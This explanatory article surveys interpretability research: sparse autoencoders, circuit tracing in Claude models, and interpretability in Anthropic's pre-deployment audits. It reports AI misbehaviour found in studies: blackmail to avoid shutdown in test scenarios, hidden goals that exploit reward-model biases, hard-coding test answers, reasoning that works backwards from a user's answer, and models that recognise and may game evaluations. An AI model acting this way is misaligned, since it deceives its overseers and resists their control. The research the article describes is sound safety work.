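- wheels: ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- fur: ReLU(x₂ − 1.5x₁)
- grass: ReLU(2.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ − 2.5)

For a picture of grass, x = (0.6, 0.8), the wheels and fur totals are −0.2 and −0.1, and ReLU sets both to 0. The grass total is 1.5 + 2 − 2.5 = 1, so the decoder returns 1 × (0.6, 0.8), which matches the input exactly. But a picture with both wheels and fur, (1, 1), would come out as 2.5 units of grass. As with the pentagon, the autoencoder works only if features are rarely active together.

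The same picture of grass also shows what the penalty does. With λ = 0.1, some possible descriptions of it cost:

| Description | Reconstruction error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 wheels and 0.8 fur | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1 grass | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 grass | 0.0025 | 0.095 | 0.0975 |
| nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first two descriptions are equally accurate, but the penalty gives the one with a single feature a lower loss. The third has an even lower loss, because understating the grass slightly reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. This bias, known as shrinkage, affects every active feature. It also removes faint ones, since leaving out a feature that is active on its own at 0.04 gives a lower loss than including it. If λ rises to 2, the description of the grass picture with the lowest loss has no active features. If λ is 0, training does not favour grass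 over a mixture of wheels and fur. Researchers have to choose a value in between, and no formula gives the right one.

### Features in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues tried the method on an MLP layer, the part of a transformer that Anthropic's 2021 analysis had left out. Their transformer had one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion recorded activations, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

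One of its features responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature and 98% of those that activate it strongly. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The neuron that tracked it most closely responded to a mixture of languages other than English, so someone examining neurons one by one would have missed the feature. The team also trained a second model from a different random start, and an SAE on that model found nearly the same feature, with a correlation of 0.91.

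The team picked that feature because it was easy to test. To judge typical ones, an author rated samples without knowing which came from features and which from neurons. On a 14-point scale, the median neuron scored 0 and the median feature sample scored 12, a score that meant the rater had a confident, specific explanation. The difference is very large, but it rests on one rater and 162 features and neurons. The gap was smaller in an automated test, in which Claude read a description of each feature or neuron and judged which tokens it would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

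The features an SAE finds might reflect patterns in the text and reveal nothing about the model. To check, the team shuffled the model's weights and trained another SAE on the resulting activations. Many of the new features responded to a single token, and the team could make little sense of the others. So training the model had given its activations structure that did not come from the text alone.

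It was harder to say how much of the layer the features explained. When the team replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides. With the largest dictionary and a weaker penalty, it kept 94.5%. These figures overstate how much people understood, because they include the contribution of features nobody could interpret.

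The features also depended on the size of the dictionary. With 512 features, a single one covered base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 features, three did. One fired more on letters and another more on digits. The third made no sense to the team until they noticed that it fired on base64 that decodes into readable text. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. They suggested that small dictionaries summarise some ideal set of finer features, but took no position on whether models are really made of features or features are just a convenient description.

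Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), working outside Anthropic, had independently published similar results a few weeks earlier in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of two small, multi-layer open models. A language model described each feature and predicted its activations from the description, and the feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. In early layers, SAE features scored well above individual dimensions of the stream and directions found by older statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. Absolute scores were also modest, with the first five features in one dictionary scoring between −0.11 and 0.57.

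### Thirty-four million features

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. This was the programme's first result on a production model. The team trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On a typical token, fewer than 300 features were active, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

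Many of the features were abstract. One fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and on photographs of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. Another fired on a variable name misspelled as "rihgt" in code, but not on the same typo in ordinary English. It also fired on other coding mistakes, such as dividing by zero.

The researchers tested what these features did by clamping them, which means holding a feature's activation at a chosen value F while the model runs:

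x′ = x + (F − fᵢ) dᵢ

Clamping a feature works like using a steering vector whose direction comes from the dictionary. When the team clamped the code-error feature to a high value, the model invented an error message for a correct program. When they clamped it to a large negative value and gave the model a faulty program, the model produced the output the program would have had without the fault. The feature evidently responds to errors and also affects how the model treats them.

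Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the bridge feature was set to ten times its highest normal value. For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of the model with this feature turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, this version would suggest spending $10 on the bridge toll, and it wrote a love story about a car that longed to drive across the bridge. The programmer Simon Willison reports in a blog post, also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, that when he asked it to name a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

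Templeton and colleagues were more interested in features that might matter for safety, and they found some for deception, power-seeking, flattery, biological weapons and hidden backdoors in code. Clamping a feature for scam emails made the model write a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do. When they turned up a flattery feature, the model said that a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses" was an unmatched genius.

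In another test, the team asked Claude to forget a word. Claude can't do this, because the word remains in the text it is processing, but it claimed that it had. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the reply. When the team clamped this feature to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. A feature for honesty had a similar effect.

These experiments show what the features can do when researchers force them far above their normal range, but not how often they cause problems in ordinary use. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the mere existence of the safety features, since a model trained on many stories of betrayal should have a concept of betrayal. They said they had not shown that any of the features were useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be.

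The dictionaries were also far from complete. Claude could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. Concepts that were common in the training text were more likely to have their own features. The team estimated that finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion working features. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million; the other 65% of its features never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding all the features in every layer by this method would take more computing power than it took to train Claude. As with the San Francisco neuron that the OpenAI team couldn't find in CLIP, a missing feature doesn't mean that the model lacks the concept.

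The team also couldn't directly measure whether a dictionary was good. The loss rewards accuracy and sparsity, but the team wanted features that people could understand and that the model really used. They once tried a different penalty that improved their standard measurements but made the features harder to interpret, and they didn't know why.

### Back to the curve detectors

Researchers could check SAEs against InceptionV1 because they already knew what some of its neurons responded to. Gorton trained SAEs on the same five early layers that the OpenAI team had surveyed, with dictionaries two to eight times the size of the layers. She then repeated the earlier study's tests with computer-drawn curves. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to orientations in the gaps between them. The network represented these orientations as combinations of neurons,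 which the earlier study had missed because it examined neurons one at a time.

Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into two features for single curves and one for the double curve. The double-curve feature might have been real, or the SAE might have failed to separate the two curves completely. When Gorton trained new SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties, the double-curve feature became weaker and the single-curve features became stronger, which suggests that the original separation was incomplete.

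She called the paper a very early report and presented examples, not a systematic survey. Fel and colleagues' later study complicates the result, because if the curve detectors are all partial readings of one continuous feature, the "missing" detectors may just be more points along the same loop, and a larger dictionary might keep finding more of them.

### Tests against simpler methods

By early 2025, SAEs had produced many striking examples, but few researchers had compared them carefully with simpler tools. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, notes that earlier successes each concerned a single case, and that some had weak comparisons. The team compared probes trained on SAE features with ordinary probes trained on the raw activations, expecting SAEs to help where data was scarce, unbalanced or badly labelled. SAE probes won on some individual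 datasets, but across 113 classification tasks they did no better under any of these conditions. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team says it had wanted SAEs to win, but that promising early results kept vanishing once it found a strong enough method to compare against.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a test closer to a real safety problem. They trained probes to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They used about 4,000 examples for training and nearly as many for testing. The test examples came from other datasets and used jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of words in a dangerous instruction.

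Probes that used only a few SAE features did worse on the new examples than an ordinary probe, which had an AUROC of about 0.999 on them. A probe with a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe with about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar examples, but was clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the SAE probes to do better, because an ordinary probe can draw on any pattern in the activations, including accidental ones, whereas a few clean concepts should carry over to unfamiliar cases.

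Part of the reason is that an SAE loses information. When Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its score on the new data fell by about 0.04 to 0.05. Another possible reason is that "harmful intent" combines many ideas in a way that no small set of features captures, however good the SAE.

Smith and colleagues acknowledged that they had mistakenly trained their first SAEs for the chat version of Gemma on ordinary text laid out as user messages, without any of the model's replies. Further training on real conversations closed about half the gap to the ordinary probe. They also came to doubt the test's assumption that a perfect SAE should beat an ordinary probe on unfamiliar data. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had earlier named scaling up SAEs as one of its two main goals. It now made basic SAE research a lower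 priority, and suspected that the field had invested too much in it.

The comparison may have been slightly unfair to SAEs. While preparing the data, the researchers noticed that an SAE feature that detected question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless requests, because all the questions were in the harmless set. They removed this and similar clues before training, which probably helped the ordinary probe too.

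SAEs also did poorly at steering. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark by Wu and colleagues in which a model had to answer a question while bringing in an unrelated concept. A language model judged whether the answer was fluent, relevant and about the concept. Telling the model to mention the concept and training it on examples both worked better than turning up an SAE feature. Peng and colleagues add that newer work has narrowed the gap, partly by choosing features better.

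These findings seem to contradict Templeton and colleagues, who usually found probes worse than their features for steering. But Templeton and colleagues built each probe from the same handful of examples they used to find the feature, while Smith and colleagues had thousands of labelled examples. SAEs may still have an advantage when someone has only one or two examples of a concept, though Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent benefit when they reduced the amount of data.

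### Discovery instead of detection

Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results all come from tasks in which researchers already knew the concept and wanted to detect it or add it to the output. Ordinary probes and prompts are well suited to such tasks. They think SAEs are most useful when researchers are trying to find an unknown concept, because a dictionary lists many candidates that nobody had to think of in advance.

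A study led by Movva asked what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or using older text-analysis methods, and human raters found them more helpful. In another study, researchers used SAE features to find that people comparing chatbot answers often preferred toxic ones.

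An unreliable feature also does less damage in this kind of work. A feature for surprise that misses half the surprising headlines is a bad detector, but it can still lead researchers to suspect that surprise matters, which they can check by labeling the headlines themselves. Templeton and colleagues made a related argument in 2024, that nobody would have thought to build a probe for internal conflict before asking Claude to forget a word.

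The question-mark feature supports this defence because it exposed a flaw that the DeepMind team wasn't looking for. Smith and colleagues doubted they would have noticed it with ordinary probes alone, and still recommended SAEs for investigating puzzling behaviour. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar dataset flaws without an SAE, by looking at which texts most strongly activated an ordinary probe. Training the probe still requires labelled examples, so this method can't help investigators who don't yet know which behaviour to look for. Auditors of a new model are often in that position, and Anthropic later used SAE features in its pre-deployment audits.

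## What does tracing a circuit in a large language model involve, and how complete is the result?

A circuit consists of features and the connections between them, but sparse autoencoders find only the features. In March 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team published a method for tracing the connections. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and a companion paper applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt.

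### Building the graph

The MLP layers, which had stopped the path expansion of 2021, were again the main obstacle. Ameisen and colleagues replaced them with transcoders. A transcoder takes the input to an MLP layer and uses sparse features to predict the layer's output, whereas an SAE rebuilds the activations it receives. The transcoder's features therefore stand in for the layer's neurons.

The team used a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

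a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) · a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) lists the activations of the features that read from it, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU is a version of ReLU that also sets positive values below a threshold to zero. Training minimizes the prediction error across all layers plus a sparsity penalty, much as for an SAE. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token.

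Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version merged them into features in layer 1. But the original model may use such a chain, in which case the simpler graph misrepresents the mechanism.

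Substituting the transcoder for all the MLP layers gives a replacement model, which only approximates the original. In tests on a small 18-layer research model, excluding tokens that were too easy to predict, the two models had the same most likely next token for 50% of prompts. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They add back the exact error at every layer and position, so that all the activations and the output match the original. They also copy the original's attention patterns and the scaling factors in its normalisation steps, and hold both fixed.

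Between features, only multiplication by fixed numbers and addition are left. The effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is:

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

The weight w(s→t) is the sum over every route from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The effects arriving at a feature add up to its value before the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature is active at 4 and has a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so it contributes 2. A "say a capital" feature is active at 3 with a weight of 0.4, so it contributes 1.2, and the error terms contribute −0.2. The total is 2 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 3. If the threshold is 1.5, "say Austin" is active at 3. Without "Texas", the total would be 1 and the feature would be off.

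Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so the next step is pruning. The researchers work out what share of each node's input comes from every earlier node, put the shares in a table A, and add up the influence along paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + …

If "Texas" supplies 60% of the input to "say Austin", and "say Austin" supplies half of the input to the final prediction, that path accounts for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of the influence on the prediction. The team keeps the nodes that together account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output. This removes about 90% of the nodes, but the pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

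People do most of the remaining work. They read the texts that activate each feature, label it, and group features that play the same role on this prompt. In one prompt that asked for an acronym, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the acronym, so the team treated the three features as one. The team tried to automate the grouping but found no method that was good enough.

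The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change the activations of one group of features in that model, often by reversing their sign, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a similar sentence. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found evidence of both.

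In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activated a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital", because it makes the names of capitals more likely. "Texas" and "say a capital" both activated "say Austin" and also raised the probability of "Austin" directly. But the graph also had a connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, which looks like a memorised shortcut.

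When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features instead weakened "say a capital" and hardly changed the Texas features. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with words that were not capitals.

The researchers then ran the same analysis on a prompt about Oakland and found a matching group of features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

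The swap is the most convincing evidence. Damaging a model at random might stop it from saying "Austin", but would be very unlikely to make it name the capital of the state the researchers had put in. The swap also avoids a weakness in some other tests. The team's editing method guarantees that some changes in other features will agree with the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues put the most weight on changes in the model's output. Similar swaps worked with places that were not US states, though some needed stronger edits.

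### Rhymes and hidden motives

The same team studied how the model writes a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the line break, before the second line had begun. They had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of that line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the next line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed them.

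Another case concerned whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted. The model had to find cos(23423), which it can't calculate unaided, and multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. In the graph, features for 4 and 5 led to 0.8, which the model wrote as the value of the cosine. It had worked backwards from the user's answer, though its written reasoning looked like an ordinary calculation. When the user's answer was changed, the model's working changed to match. But the researchers had a good idea of what they would find, so this was easier than searching a new model for unknown problems.

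The team also studied a model that colleagues had trained to have a hidden goal. The model exploited the supposed biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training, such as a preference for poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. A feature for the biases was active in all 100 short questions when the team formatted them as a conversation, but in only one without that formatting. In one example, suppressing this and related features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

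### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is their own judgement, and the published case studies all come from prompts where the method worked.

Reading a graph takes skill and time. When the method works, an experienced researcher can sometimes spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one or two hours, before any follow-up experiments. In its announcement of the research, Anthropic said that even prompts of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort, while the reasoning of newer models can run to thousands of words. The transcoder must also be trained, which Ameisen and colleagues estimated would take about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for an open model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800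 hours for one with 9 billion.

The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku failed to reproduce 21.7% of the MLP outputs, by a standard measure of error. In a graph, the missing part appears as error nodes, which influence other nodes but can't be traced back further. In one example from the 18-layer model, about 61% of the influence on the output led back through features to the words of the prompt, and the rest started at error nodes. The errors can be much larger on unusual inputs. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the team couldn't trace why the model refused.

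The team also checked how well the graphs predicted the effects of edits, without choosing favourable cases. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after an edit but much worse many layers later.

Graphs normally show only active features, although inactive features can matter just as much. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question, but familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invented an answer, a researcher may need to know why these features were off, but the graph won't include them unless the researcher adds them.

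Because of these limits, a search that found nothing wrong would be only modest evidence that a model was safe. Lindsey and colleagues thought the method might eventually help with safety audits, but warned that it could easily miss the computation that mattered.

### Checks by other researchers

In May 2025, Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source software library for the method. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it in Anthropic's fellowship programme. The library builds and displays the graphs and lets users change features to test them. In a later joint report, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and other groups counted more than 7,000 graphs made on the public website Neuronpedia. The Dallas result also held in Gemma 2 2B, a much weaker open model, whose graph contained both the step through Texas and the shortcut.

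Circuit tracing can be tested more strictly on a mechanism that researchers already understand. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used GPT-2 Small and the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found neurons that together raise the probability of later years and lower that of earlier ones. Goodfire trained its own cross-layer transcoder, built a graph for the prompt, and examined what the most influential features did for every starting year.

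Many of the features were relevant. The one with the most influence on the answer "18" fired before the later dates in lists of years, even when a date was in Roman numerals. But it promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote "62" after "90". Another feature affected the answer only when the starting year was between 6 and 14. Some seemed unrelated to the task, such as one that promoted even numbers after odd ones, and one promoted small numbers instead of large ones.

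The method found useful parts without specially designed experiments, but the circuit was messier than the 2023 account described. Goodfire suggested that choosing features from a single prompt might partly explain this, and that combining many prompts could give a cleaner circuit.

### Explaining attention

Because the method freezes the attention patterns, the graph leaves out why a head attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues gave the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The model correctly chose option B, 1945, but the graph showed little more than the model copying the letter B from the list of options. It left out the interesting part, which was how the model picked B.

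In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues filled part of this gap. They wrote the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, which splits a head's attention score into one term for each pair of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (dᵢᵀ · W_QK · dⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i at the position the head attends from, gⱼ is the activation of feature j at the position it attends to, and dᵢ and dⱼ are the two features' directions. With 200 active features at each position, there are 40,000 pairs, so the researchers look at the largest terms first.

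On the World War II question, features representing that the model was about to give a multiple-choice answer matched "correct answer" features on the text of option B. When the team suppressed the "correct answer" features there and added them to another option, the model's choice changed. The team still couldn't explain how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid that step.

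The method also gave an unexpected account of how the model answers whether a banana is yellow. Some attention heads responded when the colour and the object matched, and others when they clashed. The model did not seem to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question. Changing "yellow" to "red" only in the information that determined where these heads attended was enough to turn the answer from "Yes" to "No".

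The new graphs also have weaknesses. They use SAEs instead of transcoders, so the effects of features through MLP layers are no longer linear. Attention weights add up to 1, so a full explanation would have to cover why a head didn't attend somewhere else, which researchers still have to look for by hand. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) take another approach to explaining attention in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They split the space in which a head compares two positions into a few interpretable parts, and find that attention is high when features at the two positions line up within one of them.

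Explaining one example may also not reveal the general rule. Luger and colleagues studied an attention head that links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776" in 1776. Individual examples suggested that it worked for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the team tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

### One prompt or a whole mechanism

The 2020 curve-detector study gave an explanation of a small part of a network that was meant to hold for any image. An attribution graph covers far more of a far larger model, but only for one predicted token in one prompt. Its attention patterns and error nodes come from that prompt, so another question about a state capital requires another graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this falls short of the original aim of circuits research, to find parts and connections that keep their meaning on every input.

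A transcoder does have weights that stay the same across prompts, as InceptionV1 does. The trouble is that millions of features share the residual stream, so many pairs have large weights between them even though they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter out these meaningless connections by adjusting each weight V:

V′(i→j) = V(i→j) · E[a(i) · a(j)] / E[a(j)]

E stands for an average over a large sample of text. If features i and j are never active together, the adjusted weight is zero, even if feature i matters because it always switches feature j off.

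The team came closest to finding a general circuit in two-digit addition, where it could run all 10,000 possible problems. For 36 + 59, one set of features gave an approximate sum, near 92, another gave the last digit of 6 + 9, which is 5, and together they produced 95. When asked, the model answered that it had carried the 1, which doesn't match this mechanism. When the researchers restricted the weights to features active on these problems, most of the connections made sense and gave a general description of how the model adds. The work on addition also showed that feature labels can be unreliable. Until they plotted the features on every problem, the researchers thought the feature for adding 6 and 9 detected sums ending in 5.

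Even this account may depend on the tool. The transcoder produced a collection of separate rules, but other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation. The joint report warns that transcoders can "shatter" such shapes.

The adjusted weights have since helped researchers predict which features will change a model's behaviour. In preliminary work from May 2026, Anthropic described two features that seemed to represent green and were active when the model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect on it. Their connections to later features explained the difference, because the second fed into features for the numerical colour codes used on web pages. When the question asked for green's code instead, suppressing the second feature changed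 the answer to the code for blue.

The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten sets of similar-looking features and asked it to pick the one in each set that would affect the output. A perfect ranking would score 0, and random guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that most activated each feature, and 0.355 when it also saw the words each feature promotes and its connections to later features, which is still far from reliable.

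The researchers also tried the approach on features for desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a test in which the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. The model normally recognised that it was being tested and refused. Only one of the candidate features had connections that suggested acting out of desperation rather than just discussing it, and it was the only one that led the model to blackmail when strengthened.

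## When did interpretability first enter a pre-deployment audit, and what did it find?

Anthropic first reported interpretability results in a pre-release audit in September 2025, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had practiced in March of that year on a model that its own researchers had deliberately given a hidden goal. Lindsey and colleagues also examined that model with attribution graphs.

### A rehearsal with a known answer

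Auditors of an ordinary new model can't tell how much they have missed, because nobody has a list of its flaws. To get around this, in an auditing game one group gives a model a flaw on purpose, and other people, who don't know what it is, try to find it. In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (March 2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, then trained it not to reveal this goal. Four teams with different access to the model looked for the goal, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026).

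Four teams are a small sample, and no team can play again once it knows the answer. Anthropic therefore had AI agents replay the game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described the results in July 2025. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the goal in 13% of runs, often failing because it stuck with an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. In one run, the interpretability tools led an agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and a check confirmed it.

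Anthropic concluded that the interpretability tools and the ability to search the training data were key to winning the game. But it had developed and scored the agents on the same game, so the percentages may be too high. The game also involved only one flawed model.

Sheshadri and colleagues later ran a similar comparison on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as constant flattery or a bias against AI regulation. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per run. With chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write varied fragments of plain text for the model under investigation to continue.

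The way a model acquires its flaw may explain some of the difference between the two studies. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had fairly mild training against confessing. Marks and colleagues had also used such documents. For models that had learned from example conversations, the tools made almost no difference, and when the training against confessing was stronger they made the results slightly worse.

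SAEs sometimes gave the agent a useful lead. On one model with a bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. But two black-box tools reached 15 of 16 on that model. Another model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

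### What the Claude 4 assessment borrowed

In May 2025, two months after the paper on the game, Anthropic published its first broad alignment assessment, which covered Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said the assessment built on the hidden-objectives research. The methods it named from that research were behavioural. Testers began the model's private reasoning with words that invited honest reflection and let the model continue, or got it to write in a voice other than its usual assistant persona. Early versions of the model claimed goals ranging from spreading internet memes to ending human civilisation. The final version usually stated harmless goals.

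The May system card lists "lightweight interpretability pilots" among its checks for hidden goals, but gives no separate results for them. Anthropic described the whole assessment as a first pilot, and it left out most of the mechanistic interpretability tools that Anthropic expected to become important in audits. The September card was the first to give interpretability results that outsiders could examine.

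The behavioural tests, meanwhile, had a large effect on Claude Opus 4. Early versions readily followed harmful system prompts (the standing instructions a business gives the model) and would even help plan terrorist attacks. The researchers discovered that they had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of training, so they restored it and made several other changes. An early version also repeated details from fictional scenarios in Anthropic's own safety research. About 150,000 published transcripts of those experiments had ended up in its training text, and the team added training examples to counter them.

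The May assessment also looked for signs that the model knew it was being tested. A classifier searched 414 simulated conversations for remarks suggesting this and found 5 possible cases for Claude Opus 4 and 18 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic thought the remarks were too rare to invalidate its results, but it did not yet have the data to say whether models that made them behaved differently in real use.

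### A model that recognised its tests

Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an automated auditor, a Claude model that plays out scenarios with it. In about 13% of the transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 objected that the situation was a test or a trick. In one, a simulated user kept reversing their political opinions, and Sonnet 4.5 replied that people don't change their minds like that and that the user seemed to be testing it.

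Two outside groups also found that the model mentioned being tested more often than earlier Claude models did. In scenarios built by the UK AI Security Institute, an early version mentioned being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, found unambiguous references to testing in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1.

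The model's safety scores had also become very good. Anthropic gave it about 52,000 prompts from scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage a rival's research or frame a user for a crime, and it took deceptive actions twice. In one blackmail scenario from the May assessment, Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed an engineer in 84% of trials.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. Models that say they are in a test rarely go on to do anything harmful, so a good score may only mean that the model behaved more carefully because it recognised the test.

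Anthropic first tried to make its tests more believable by having a second model reject the auditor's obviously unrealistic messages. This reduced evaluation awareness by about 25% and increased misaligned behaviour, which here includes both helping users do harm and doing harm unprompted, by about 5%. Another option was to discard every trial in which the model mentioned a test, but this works only if the model always says when it suspects one. Transformer's news report on the audit, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, compares relying on such remarks to expecting a student to report their own cheating to the exam supervisor.

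The Security Institute had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was no better than earlier models at identifying tests when asked directly whether a scenario was one. Anthropic thought the model had been able to do this since near the start of the later stages of training, and that further training made it act on the ability more. To find out whether the model also recognised tests without saying so, the team had to look at its activations.

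### What changed during training

Anthropic described its white-box audit as "the first such investigation of a frontier language model, to our knowledge". The qualifier is sensible because another company could have done the same work without publishing it.

The first part was a search for anything notable that had changed inside the model, without deciding in advance what to look for. Researchers call this model diffing. The team trained an SAE on the middle layer of a version of the model from partway through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After checking that the SAE worked about equally well on other versions, they used it to compare an early post-training version with the final model. For each feature i, they calculated

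change(i) = average of fᵢ in the final model − average of fᵢ in the early version

where fᵢ is the feature's activation and the average covers every token in a set of texts. If a feature averaged 0.1 early on and 0.4 at the end, its change would be 0.3. The team then ranked the features by their increase.

They did this for eight sets of texts. Four consisted of honeypots, staged situations that give the model an opportunity to misbehave. One of these was a synthetic set written by a language model, and the other three were about blackmail, research sabotage and financial crime. Two more sets asked for the model's opinions or tested it for sycophancy. The last two, random documents from its training text and ordinary chat questions, were mainly controls.

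Four features attracted the team's attention:

- Fake or suspicious content, which responds to false statements and makes words such as "fraud" more likely.
- Fictional content and entities.
- Machine-generated text, which also responds to boilerplate and nonsense.
- Rationalism and AI safety, which responds to discussions of AI risk and to the online communities where people have them.

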